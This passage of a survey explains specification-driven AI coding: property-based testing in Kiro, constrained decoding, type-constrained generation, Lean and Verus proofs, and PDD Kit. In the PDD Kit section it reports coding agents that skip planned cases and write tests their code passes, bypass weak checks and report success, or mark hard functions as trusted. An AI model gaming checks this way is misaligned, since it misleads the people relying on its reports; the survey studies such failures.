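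Dakwala, in *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, describes a bug in the storage Kiro had built for a chat application. Users of the application save an API key, a kind of password, under the name of each AI provider. The property being tested was that loading a saved key returns the same key. On the 75th random trial, the provider name was `__proto__` and the program returned an empty object. In JavaScript, `__proto__` is a special field that links an object to the one it inherits from. JavaScript ignored the attempt to store text there, and loading the field returned the inherited object. Attackers could not have exploited the bug in the code as it stood, but a later change might have made it dangerous. Kiro fixed it by storing the keys in an object that inherits from nothing.

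Kiro found the bug partly because the testing library's developers, drawing on experience, had included `__proto__` among its test strings, and partly by luck. Kiro runs 100 trials by default. If each trial had a 1 in 75 chance of exposing the bug, 100 trials would miss it with probability (74/75)¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. That estimate is rough because it rests on one failure, but it shows how much weaker sampling is than a proof. More trials help only if the generator can produce the input that triggers the bug.

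### Fixing a bug and preserving the rest

Coding agents often change more than the bug they were supposed to fix. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* presents a workflow that states in advance what may change. A *bug condition* C picks out the inputs that trigger the bug, and a postcondition P defines a correct result for them. If *f* is the old program and *f′* the repaired one, the repair has to satisfy two properties:

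- **Fix:** whenever C(*x*) is true, *f′*(*x*) satisfies P.
- **Preserve:** whenever C(*x*) is false, *f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

The example is a binary search tree, which keeps smaller values to the left of each node and larger values to the right. To delete 5 when it has 3 on its left and 7 on its right, the program should replace it with 7, the smallest value on the right. The faulty program started its search one step too low, at the left child of 7, and crashed because 7 has none. When the right child has a left child, the smallest value is in that left child's subtree, so the search works. C is therefore the condition that the deleted node has two children and its right child has no left child. P is the property that the deletion doesn't crash, removes the value and keeps the tree in order.

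Kiro shows the user C, P and the suspected cause before it writes any tests or code. It then generates hundreds of random trees and runs the old program on them. On this program, the fix tests should fail and the preservation tests should pass. If the fix tests pass, the diagnosis was wrong. After the repair, both sets should pass. For a memory leak in RocketMQ, a large messaging system, the repair was again a single line, but Kiro had to protect five paths through the surrounding code.

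This approach requires little from the user, because the old program serves as the specification for every input outside C. It also preserves any bugs nobody has noticed. If C is too narrow, the tests pass only if some of the faulty cases stay faulty. Kiro's developers add that performance problems and race conditions, where the result depends on timing, are hard to express as properties.

### Evidence from outside Amazon

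Kiro's articles consist mostly of worked examples. They cite a 2024 study by Norheim and colleagues, from MIT and Airbus, which found only weak evidence that language models could formalise requirements. Kiro's developers respond that models did well on individual criteria in their own evaluation, but they give no figures for accuracy or false alarms.

Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, conducted the broadest independent study of spec-driven development. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories. Most practitioners found that specifications made agents more reliable, but couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting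 and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that the code was better.

The study also raises doubts about how carefully people review specifications. Most interviewees who used the tools read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Teams may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but an approval step does little good if people don't read what they approve. Agarwal and colleagues suggest focusing human effort on acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished feature has to meet.

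Only one interviewee mainly used Kiro, and only 13 of the 266 repositories contained its files, so the study provides more evidence about the practice than about Kiro. Kiro's guidelines call for requirements that leave open how to build the software, but the study found that 75% of Kiro's requirements documents devoted at least one section to this, compared with 88% for Spec Kit.

The trials of Spec Kit don't settle the question either. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports an uncontrolled four-month pilot in three web-development teams. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, ran 128 trials on 32 features and found that having the agent consult the existing code at each phase raised quality, as scored by a model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Both versions they compared used the spec-driven workflow, so the trials don't show whether either beats a plain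 prompt.

### When requirements and tests drift apart

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code and its specification can fail to match. Suppose a specification requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes. The implementation has drifted if the agent writes code that waits 60 minutes, while the specification has decayed if the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code. Automatic checks may reveal the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is right.

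Checks can miss a mismatch between the design and the code. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, describes an experiment with IBM's coding tool Bob in which the design for a shopping cart changed from 30 days to 90, but the code and tests still used 30. Every test passed because the tests compared the code with the old decision. Every requirement also remained linked to its test, since the links recorded only which test belonged to which requirement.

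Kiro could fail in the same way if nobody regenerated its property tests after a change. Thousands of random carts would still pass tests for the old 30-day limit. It would be safer to borrow from the bug-fixing workflow by writing a new test for 90 days, confirming that it fails on the old code, and only then changing the code.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele proposes keeping less prose. The team writes a short brief for each change and deletes most of it once the change ships. It moves lasting rules into tests, types, database constraints and other artefacts it already maintains. The team has to deal with a failed database constraint but can easily ignore an outdated paragraph. However, people who can't read code lose the plain-English requirements that made Kiro accessible to them.

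### Do ordinary applications have useful properties?

Many programmers doubt that property-based testing suits everyday business software. An online shop, for example, mostly moves data between forms, a database and a payment service. It has little self-contained logic with rules that always hold, and the rules it does have change often. Random testing can also waste effort on failures that customers never cause, such as a page layout broken by a 500-letter product name with no spaces. Kiro's documentation partly supports these doubts. According to it, requirements that rely on outside services may need simulated versions of those services or ordinary tests.

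Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that properties are worth the trouble as a way to communicate with AI agents. Natural language can express almost anything, but its imprecision makes it hard to state exact requirements and refine them step by step. A property is precise, and programmers can write it as an ordinary function without learning a separate logic. Pierce cites engineers at the company Quviq, who turned AutoSAR, a 3,000-page standard for car software, into an executable specification. Their tests found more than 200 faults, including over 100 inconsistencies in the standard itself. He also cites similar tests that found several new bugs in the file-sharing service Dropbox.

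These successes come mostly from infrastructure, where the sceptics already accept that properties are useful. Pierce concedes that writing properties requires abstract thinking and doesn't suit every situation. His more helpful evidence for business software comes from a study at the trading firm Jane Street, where developers mostly relied on a few simple patterns, such as checking that data survived being saved and loaded, that a result was always valid, or that two versions of a program agreed. These patterns fit many parts of ordinary applications. A customer's address should survive a save, a refund should never exceed the payment, and a rewritten price calculation should match the old one. The API-key storage bug was of this kind and occurred in a routine feature for saving settings.

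Pierce mentions Kiro as an example of an AI tool that can help people find such properties, but he warns against letting such tools write specifications alone. In Kiro, a model can draft the requirements, the properties, the tests and the code, so the same misunderstanding can appear in all four. As with Aporia's one-line summaries, a user can approve "a refund never exceeds the payment" without noticing that the generated test checks each refund separately and would allow two full refunds for the same order.

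## Types that limit what a model can write

Property tests sample a program's inputs, while a type checker covers all of them but usually checks a much weaker statement. A *type signature* lists the kinds of values a function takes and returns, and the compiler rejects a function whose code doesn't match. Programmers in typed languages write signatures anyway, so this small specification takes almost no extra work.

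Here is the signature of a function that keeps the items of a list that pass some test. It is in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript:

```typescript
function filter<T>(items: T[], keep: (item: T) => boolean): T[]
```

`T` stands for any type, `T[]` is a list of items of that type, and `keep` is the test. The function has to work for every type, so its code has no way of making a new item. Every element of the result must therefore come from `items`. (A programmer can break this guarantee with loopholes such as TypeScript's `any`, which turns checking off.)

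The guarantee is real but weak, because all three of these function bodies compile:

```typescript
return items.filter(keep);              // correct
return items.filter(x => !keep(x));     // keeps the wrong items
return [];                              // always empty
```

The signature is sound, since it accepts every correct filter, but far from complete. A type signature would help even less with the duplicates request. Under both readings, the function takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, so the type can't distinguish one that returns [1,2,3,4] from one that returns [1,3,4].

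### Masking invalid tokens

Software can also enforce a specification while the model is writing. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *Constrained decoding* sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make a valid output impossible, and scales up the rest so they add to 1.

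The most common use is to make a model answer in JSON, a text format for labelled data. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. Suppose a schema for support tickets allows only the statuses `open` and `closed`, and the model has written `{"status": "`. The model gives `pending` a probability of 0.5, `open` 0.3 and `closed` 0.2. The software masks `pending` and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which gives `open` 0.6 and `closed` 0.4. The answer will fit the schema, but it will be wrong if the ticket is pending.

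*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained decoding systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on about 10,000 real-world schemas and found gaps in their coverage. A developer who relies on a schema therefore has to check that the system enforces every part of it.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Models often solve a problem better if they write out the steps first, and a rigid format can interfere with this. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON and similar formats. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working through the problem. On classification tasks, where the model only had to choose from a list, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better.

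*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply on behalf of .txt, a company that sells tools for constrained decoding, argued that the comparison was unfair. The original results gave some support to this view. JSON mode guaranteed valid JSON but did not fix the fields. When Tam and colleagues tried a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1% on the last-letter task, against 83.1% in free text. On grade-school mathematics, however, free text scored higher, at 94.6% against 91.7%.

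*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of masking tokens. It tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also masked invalid tokens, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format.

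Masking can still make a model's answers much less accurate. With XML, another data format, it cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. This didn't happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on that format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can also take up a significant part of a very small model's capacity, leaving a wrong answer in a valid format.

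Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking the final answer cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and *y* is the right answer. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to *y*. Masking divides the probability of each token in *y* by the *Z* for its step, so over *T* steps

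*P*(*y* with masking) = *P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *P*(*y*)

because no *Z* is larger than 1. In the ticket example *Z* is 0.5, so the probability of `open` rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The proof assumes the same prompt and the same reasoning with and without masking, and a constraint that accepts the right answer. If the right answer is `pending`, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.

In a matching experiment on the last-letter task, a second model extracted the answers from finished reasoning. Masking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models that did the reasoning. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which may remove good steps as well as bad ones. It is therefore consistent with the further 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues' models lost to masking, since those models had to reason inside the required format.

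Both groups' results support letting the model reason freely first. One way is to call the model twice, first to solve the problem in ordinary prose and then to put the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in two, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. *CRANE* (2025) does both steps in one call. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, and the software then masks invalid tokens until the closing marker.

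### Enforcing TypeScript's types

Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code, where a constraint can determine which programs are acceptable as well as how an answer looks. A grammar alone rules out few bad programs. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by six open-weight models were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, so they built a system that also masks tokens that would lead to type errors.

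An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it treats an unfinished program as an error. The system has to know whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one. Take this function, which the model has partly written:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. After `parseInt(num`, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. The system still can't reject `num` as soon as it appears, because the model could extend it to `num.toString()`, which is a string.

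The system finds such continuations by searching a graph in which each point is a type and each link is an operation that turns one type into another. From `number`, the link `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. The system therefore allows `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`. Because the graph can be infinite, the search skips very complicated types, so it occasionally rejects valid code.

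This search is part of a *prefix automaton*, a machine that reads the program character by character and keeps track of the declared variables, their types and the type that must come next. Mündler and colleagues designed it so that every state it can reach can lead to a complete, well-typed program. If a new token leaves the automaton in at least one state, the program can still be finished, and the system keeps the token. Otherwise, the system rejects the token and draws another. It saves a great deal of time by checking only the tokens it draws. With the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

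On TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, type constraints cut the number of programs with compilation errors by 75% and 56%, respectively. Perfect enforcement of the grammar would have cut it by only 9% and 5%. The share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% on average, relative to its previous value. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, the share rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Only 17 of that model's 636 programs had failed to compile without the constraints, so there were few for the constraints to fix. The constraints helped more when models had to repair programs that didn't compile, raising the number of correct repairs by 37% on average. Generation took 39% longer with the constraints on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

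The system covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let the models write without constraints. If a program failed to compile, the model tried again with the constraints on. This could hardly lower the score, because a program that doesn't compile is already wrong. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the constraints.

### When the checker blocks correct code

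Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment but constrained every program from the start. The models now did worse than with no constraints. Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval with constraints and 82.3% without. Models did significantly better without constraints in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, and the other two showed no significant difference.

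One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Gemma 2 2B called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. The system blocked the call after the model had written `is`, so the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote an unused helper called `isN`. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

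Of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint and that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982, or 23%. The checker is unsound as a specification of valid TypeScript because it rejects correct programs, so it breaks the assumption behind Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the constraint accepts the right answer. (Biagiola and colleagues call the checker "incomplete", meaning that it doesn't accept the whole language.)

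The team tested this explanation on TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to enforce in full. Enforcing it raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5-32B gained one percentage point, and the newer 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5%. A constraint does the most damage when it forbids something the model habitually writes. When the team then banned the optional space before each equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%. Banning comments had almost no effect.

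These results favour letting a capable model write freely and then running the compiler on its code, as coding agents already can. Type constraints during generation look more useful for small models and for languages that models handle poorly. They are also hard to apply to closed models, because the companies that run these models don't usually give outsiders the full token probabilities.

### Typed holes

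Types can also guide a model before it writes, without blocking anything. A *typed hole* is a placeholder for missing code, and the editor knows what type that code must have. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Hazel, a research language whose editor inserts holes to keep unfinished programs meaningful.

Their main example is an application for painting with emoji. The programmer writes a one-line comment and the type of a function called `update`, and leaves a hole for its code:

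```text
let update: (Model, Action) -> Model = ?? in
```

The function takes the picture's current state and a user action, and returns the new state. Given only this line, a model has to guess what `Model` and `Action` contain. Hazel's *language server*, which gives an editor information about the code, looks up both definitions, then the definitions they refer to, and so on. It also finds existing functions that return relevant types, such as one that clears the grid, and puts their signatures in the prompt. After the model fills the hole, the server can return any errors for up to two rounds of correction.

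Blinn and colleagues wrote five small web applications for the test, so that no model could have seen them in training, and had GPT-4 fill in each `update` function 20 times per setting. The table shows the average share of tests passed:

| Information given to GPT-4 | Hazel | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and signature only | 0% | 0% |
| Plus type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| Plus relevant function signatures | 48% | 73% |
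| Plus up to two rounds of error messages | 76% | 80% |
| All the application's code, with error rounds | 79% | 76% |

Prompts that included function signatures but not the type definitions scored 0% in both languages. The model needs the definitions because it can't use a function properly without knowing what its arguments contain. The applications were so small that including all the code worked about as well as selecting the relevant parts, so the study can't show how much selection would help in a large project. For TypeScript, the team picked the function signatures by hand because the language server offered no direct way to find them.

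Even with all this information, types did not prevent every mistake. In one attempt, GPT-4 painted a heart in a cell that it should have cleared with an empty string. Both are strings, so the compiler did not report an error.

Later work has extended the idea. In *LACUNA* (2026), a Scala program can contain a call such as `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in ordinary language and `T` is the type of the result. When the program reaches the call, a model writes code for the task, and the Scala compiler checks that code before it runs. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) proposes connecting the language server to a verifier, so that an editor command can produce only code that the verifier has proved correct.

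Agents don't always use this kind of help. In the preliminary study *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to find the files responsible for six bugs in the Python library Requests. When it could choose between text search and a language server, it never used the language server. That was sensible, since the bug reports usually named the relevant code and text search used fewer tokens. Filling a hole is a different task, and Hazel's server adds the definitions without a request from the model.

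### Types that state more

Richer type systems can rule out the empty list and the misplaced heart. A *refinement type* adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, such as "a list no longer than the input". In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca favours liquid types, which are refinement types whose conditions are simple enough for an SMT solver to check automatically, so the programmer writes the condition but no proof. Liquid types can express, for example, that a program must not read from a file after closing it.

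With *dependent types*, a type can refer to the values in the program and state almost any mathematical property of them. Here is a dependent type for the duplicates function in Lean:

```lean
def removeDuplicates (xs : List Int) :
  { ys : List Int // ∀ x, x ∈ ys ↔ xs.count x = 1 }
```

The function returns a list `ys` and a proof that `ys` meets the condition from the Dafny contract. The condition is now part of the return type rather than a separate annotation on the function. A function that always returns the empty list can't supply the proof, so Lean rejects it.

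| Type of the result | Wrong answer for `[1,2,3,2,4]` that still fits | Extra work for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| List of integers | `[7,7,7,7,7,7]` | None |
| List no longer than the input (refinement) | `[1,2,3,4]` | The condition |
| List with the proof above (dependent) | `[1,1,3,4]` | The condition and a proof |

The boundary between the last two rows depends partly on habit. Fonseca notes that programmers can write proofs by hand in LiquidHaskell, a refinement type system, and can leave simple proofs to Lean's automation.

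Until recently, a strong reason to prefer refinement types was that few people had the time or skill to write long proofs. Fonseca thinks AI models have largely removed this advantage, although it may return if the price of running them rises. Somebody still has to check that the condition is the right one. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) doubts that a programming language can solve this problem.

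### A web application in Lean

Paul Butcher's *A complete production webapp in Lean* (2026) shows how much types and theorems can cover in ordinary software. The application manages a to-do list and has the usual parts of a commercial service, including sign-in, a database and an AI assistant. Users can also connect their own AI agents.

Some of its guarantees come from types alone. Each address on the site, or *route*, has a type that specifies what information it carries. If a programmer or coding agent changes a route but forgets to update a link to it, the program no longer compiles. The page markup has types too, so placing a `<div>` inside a `<p>`, which HTML forbids, is a type error. Other guarantees needed theorems. One proves that the finished pages are always well-formed HTML, and another that saved chat messages are unchanged when read back.

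Each agent that a user connects carries an access token that lists its permissions. The theorem `nothing_mutates_without_write` states that an agent without the `todos:write` permission can't reach any tool that changes anything. This protection doesn't depend on how the agent behaves or what instructions somebody inserts into its prompt.

Butcher reports that coding agents produced better work in Lean, with fewer tokens and far fewer rounds of debugging, and that, broadly speaking, "if it compiles it works". This is one developer's experience, without a comparison project in another language. The claim is plausible for broken links and malformed pages, which the compiler catches while the agent can still fix them. The permission theorem is more limited. A user who wants an agent to tick off one finished task has to grant it `todos:write`, and the theorem then doesn't stop the agent from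 ticking off the wrong task.

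## Contracts proved for every input: PDD Kit

Butcher stated his permission rule as a Lean theorem, so anyone who wants to check it has to read Lean. GitHub Next (GitHub's research group) and Microsoft Research published a prototype called PDD Kit in November 2026 that lets a team state and approve a similar rule in plain English. Software turns the rule into a contract for Verus, the verifier for Rust. A coding agent writes the program, and Verus has to prove that the program meets the contract for every input.

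GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents proof-driven development (PDD) as a response to plans that agents don't have to follow. An agent may skip a case in the plan and then write tests that its code passes, so nobody notices the omission until something breaks. If a contract covers the skipped case, the proof fails.

### From a sentence to an approved plan

The project's example is the rule "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." A token is data that a website issues when a user logs in. The user's browser sends it back with each later request, and the site uses it to decide what the user may do. Someone who wrongly received an admin token for an online shop might be able to change prices or read other customers' orders.

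The team writes the rule in Chopin, GitHub Next's shared planning document, where several people and agents can work at once. A component called pdd-plan reads the existing code, explains it, and asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask. People settle these questions on *decision cards*. For the token rule, the cards might ask:

- Can a suspended admin still log in?
- Must every admin receive an admin token, or can the site give some of them ordinary ones?
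- If someone stops being an admin, does their current token keep working until it expires?

The sentence about admin accounts answers none of these questions. pdd-plan records the team's answers in an *intent artifact*, a document that connects what people meant to the formal specification. The plan also sets the *trusted boundary*, which separates the code Verus will prove from the code the team must take on trust. Two reviewers must approve the plan.

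Requiring a second reviewer makes sense because two people may answer the question about ordinary tokens differently without realising it. It could also help with the single-author specifications that Agarwal and colleagues found, but a second approval adds little if both reviewers skim.

### The contract and its proof

Microsoft describes Verus as a tool based on SMT solvers. Its contracts sit inside ordinary Rust code. Here is an illustrative contract for the token rule, with code that satisfies it:

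```rust
// Illustrative example, not PDD Kit's own output
fn issue_token(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    requires
        !account.suspended,
    ensures
        token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin,
        token.user_id == account.id,
{
    Token { user_id: account.id, is_admin: account.is_admin }
}
```

- **`fn issue_token …`** declares a function that reads an account and returns a token. Verus adds the name `token` before the type so that the contract can refer to the result.
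- **`!account.suspended`** is the precondition. `!` means "not", so the account must not be suspended.
- **`token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin`**, the first postcondition, is the team's rule. If the token gives admin rights, the account must be an admin account.
- **`token.user_id == account.id`** makes the token belong to the person who logged in. Without this line, an admin's login could produce an admin token in another user's name.
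- **The line in braces** is the program itself, which copies both values from the account.

To prove the team's rule, Verus has the solver look for an account that isn't an admin account but receives an admin token. The code gives `token.is_admin` the same value as `account.is_admin`, so no such account exists. If the agent had written `account.is_admin || account.is_staff` instead, where `||` means "or", a staff member who isn't an admin would receive an admin token, and Verus would reject the code. A test would catch this mistake only if it included a login by such a staff member.

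Small changes to the contract can make the proof much less useful:

| Rule in the contract | Code | Does Verus accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| `token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin` | Gives nobody an admin token | Yes |
| `token.is_admin == account.is_admin` | Gives nobody an admin token | No |
| As in the top row, but `requires account.is_admin` | Gives everybody an admin token | Yes |

The top row follows the team's sentence literally, although it locks every admin out of admin work. In the bottom row, the precondition already guarantees the postcondition, so the code can do anything with `is_admin`. Callers now have to check that the account is an admin account. Verus enforces this for calls from verified code, but unverified Rust code can call the function without any check.

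These contracts cover only the moment when the site issues the token, so they don't deal with an admin who loses the role after logging in. To stop the old token from working, the team would also need a contract for the function that checks tokens on each request.

### What Verus proves and what the team trusts

A login also depends on code that Verus can't prove. GitHub Next gives third-party cryptography libraries and user interfaces as examples. A second component, pdd-prove, runs Verus on the code on the proved side of the trusted boundary and tests the rest. A language model also reviews the work for gaps, and any it finds go back to the coding agent.

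For a typical login, the evidence might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only admin accounts get admin tokens | Proof for every account |
| The password library accepts only the right password | Tests with chosen passwords |
| The database returns the account of the person logging in | Tests with sample accounts |
| The page shows an error after a wrong password | Tests of the interface |

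The proof can depend on the tested parts. If the database returns the wrong account, `issue_token` will copy the wrong person's rights even though it has been proved correct. Verus also lets a programmer attach a contract to an outside function and assume that it holds, so one false assumption can undermine every proof that uses it.

When the work is finished, the team gets a pull request (a proposed change to its code) with the proved code and *receipts*, which show whether each result is backed by proof or by tests. The person who merges the change reads the receipts instead of every line of code.

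*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) provides independent evidence that a project needs both kinds. In that study, an agent used GNATprove, a verifier for the SPARK programming language. Human review of the specifications, tests against known correct answers, and interoperability tests found some defects that the prover had missed. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success. An agent using Verus could bypass a check by marking a difficult function as trusted, which is a good reason for people to approve the boundary before the agent starts.

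Sometimes no program can satisfy the contract. Suppose the team adds a rule that engineers on call always get admin tokens:

```rust
account.on_call ==> token.is_admin,
```

One rule now requires giving an admin token to an on-call engineer who isn't an admin, and the other forbids it. The agent could rewrite the code forever without getting a proof. PDD Kit sends such contradictions back to the planning document for people to resolve. Here, the team could make on-call engineers admins or add an exception to the original rule. Kiro looks for such conflicts before any code exists, whereas PDD Kit's diagram shows them coming back from the proof stage.

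A contradictory precondition is harder to notice than contradictory postconditions because the proof succeeds instead of failing. If a contract requires an account to be both suspended and not suspended, no account qualifies, so Verus accepts any code.

### The Pet Store trial

Microsoft Research's post *Formally verifying agent-written full-stack web apps with PDD Kit* describes how the developers tried PDD Kit on Pet Store, a demonstration shop in Rust. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the post, the team specified the login logic in Chopin and proved it with Verus, which exposed bugs already in the code. The developer reviewed only the intent and didn't read the generated code line by line.

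The most encouraging result is the discovery of bugs in the old code. A vacuous contract would have accepted that code, so the discovery suggests that the contract ruled out something that mattered. However, Verus also checks for some faults that no contract covers, such as numbers too large for their type. The summary doesn't name or count the bugs, so it is hard to tell how much the specification helped find them.

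Login was also a favourable choice because it is a small part of a shop, its rules are fairly stable, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the effort. Le Fil IA notes that the trial covered a single component of a demonstration shop and that the method has yet to be shown to work on a real codebase. The word "full-stack" in the title describes the application, and the proof does not cover the whole stack.

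The summary gives no figures for the time people spent, the cost of running the models or the number of bugs that remained, and it does not compare the process with ordinary code review. GitHub Next shows a chart in which longer planning replaces most of the review, but the caption describes the widths as "illustrative, not measured". The trial therefore shows that the process can work for a login, but not that it saves time or that people who approve the intent understand it correctly.

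### Verified application state at Midspiral

Midspiral, another project, uses Dafny to verify the state of web applications, meaning the data that changes as people use them. On a task board, for example, a useful rule would be that every card is in exactly one column. A condition that must always hold is called an *invariant*. Proving it takes two steps. The starting state must satisfy the invariant, and every action must preserve it. An illustrative Dafny version of the second step is:

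```dafny
lemma ActionKeepsInvariant(s: State, a: Action)
  requires Inv(s)
  ensures Inv(Apply(s, a))
{ }
```

If the invariant holds in state `s`, it must still hold after any action `a`. Together, the two steps cover action sequences of any length. The interface can change freely as long as it alters the data only through these actions.

Midspiral's LemmaScript project includes a rate limiter, which stops a client from sending a server too many requests. A simple limiter counts requests in fixed periods. If it allows 100 per minute, a client can send 200 within two seconds by sending 100 at the end of one minute and 100 at the start of the next. According to Reservoir, the online registry of Lean packages, LemmaScript demonstrates this fault and verifies a limiter that rejects the excess. The verified limiter runs in a working web server.

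Its trusted boundary consists of two named assumptions, that the clock never runs backwards and that the store handles each client's updates one at a time. Without the second, two requests arriving together could both read a count of 99 and both get through, bringing the total to 101. Because the assumptions are named, whoever runs the server knows what to test.

Another LemmaScript example is software that coordinates AI agents. One function orders tasks by their dependencies, and its full proof took 23 helper lemmas and 115 loop invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop). A reader who wants to know what the function guarantees can skip these and read its contract. In the discussion of *From Intent to Proof*, a supporter of Midspiral's approach likewise argues that specifications are much easier to inspect than full implementations. Another participant replies that subtle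 mistakes can easily make complex specifications impossible to satisfy. The supporter says this hasn't yet been a problem in applications as small as theirs.

### A banking specification in Z

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) takes a different approach to an online banking service. The user works in ordinary language with some mathematics, and a model reviews the specification, helps with proofs and writes the program. The model also translates the specification into Z, a notation based on sets and logic that long predates language models, but the user sees the more readable version.

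The central invariant is that transfers neither create nor destroy money. If *B*(*a*) is the balance of account *a* before a transfer of amount *f*, and *B′*(*a*) is the balance afterwards, then

Σ *B′*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*a*) − *f* + *f* = Σ *B*(*a*)

because the transfer takes *f* from one account and adds it to another. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the Python program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the invariant stayed the same. Each scheduled transfer is still an ordinary transfer when it runs.

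The model's Z contract named the user sending the money but didn't require that user to own the source account, so it would have allowed Alice to send money from Bob's account. Farchi found this on review and restored the precondition. The proof could not have revealed the omission, because stealing money doesn't change the total.

Another gap in the proof is that it assumes the two accounts are different without stating this as a condition. If someone transfers 30 from an account with a balance of 100 to the same account, the formula gives the account two balances, 70 and 130. A program that calculated both balances before saving either could leave the account at 130, creating money.

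The program also checks the total before and after each transfer as it runs. Farchi points out that such a check may pass only because the simulation never exercises the risky cases. He therefore asked the model to list what a run should cover, and the list included successful and rejected transfers, different users and accounts, and several transfers in one step. Farchi judged the list adequate, and the program reported 100% coverage, but nothing on the list requires a transfer from an account to itself.

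Unlike PDD Kit, the method doesn't prove that the generated code follows the specification. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, describes the ability to prove a specification directly about the running code as a core advantage of languages such as Verus. Farchi calls the work a case study rather than a controlled experiment, and it is better evidence for reading contracts carefully than for leaving code unread.

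### Do users need to understand formal methods?

GitHub Next tells users that no part of PDD Kit requires a formal methods background. On the same page, it warns about "vibe verification", in which a model proves code against a vacuous specification that it wrote. GitHub Next says that "a green checkmark on the wrong spec is worse than no checkmark", because people take it as assurance.

The promise is believable for the proofs. Crichton, who knows Rust well but had little experience with Verus, verified a compact data structure for sets of numbers. He wrote most of the specifications by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. But he could read the specifications, and the structure only had to behave like an ordinary mathematical set, whereas a company's rules for admin access have no standard definition to compare them with.

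Much of the evidence that agents can write Verus proofs also comes from tasks where the specification already exists. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, notes on a talk about coding agents, lists benchmark tasks from a memory allocator, a storage system and other research projects. The notes put work where a model writes both the specification and the code in a separate line of research, because people then have to trust something different.

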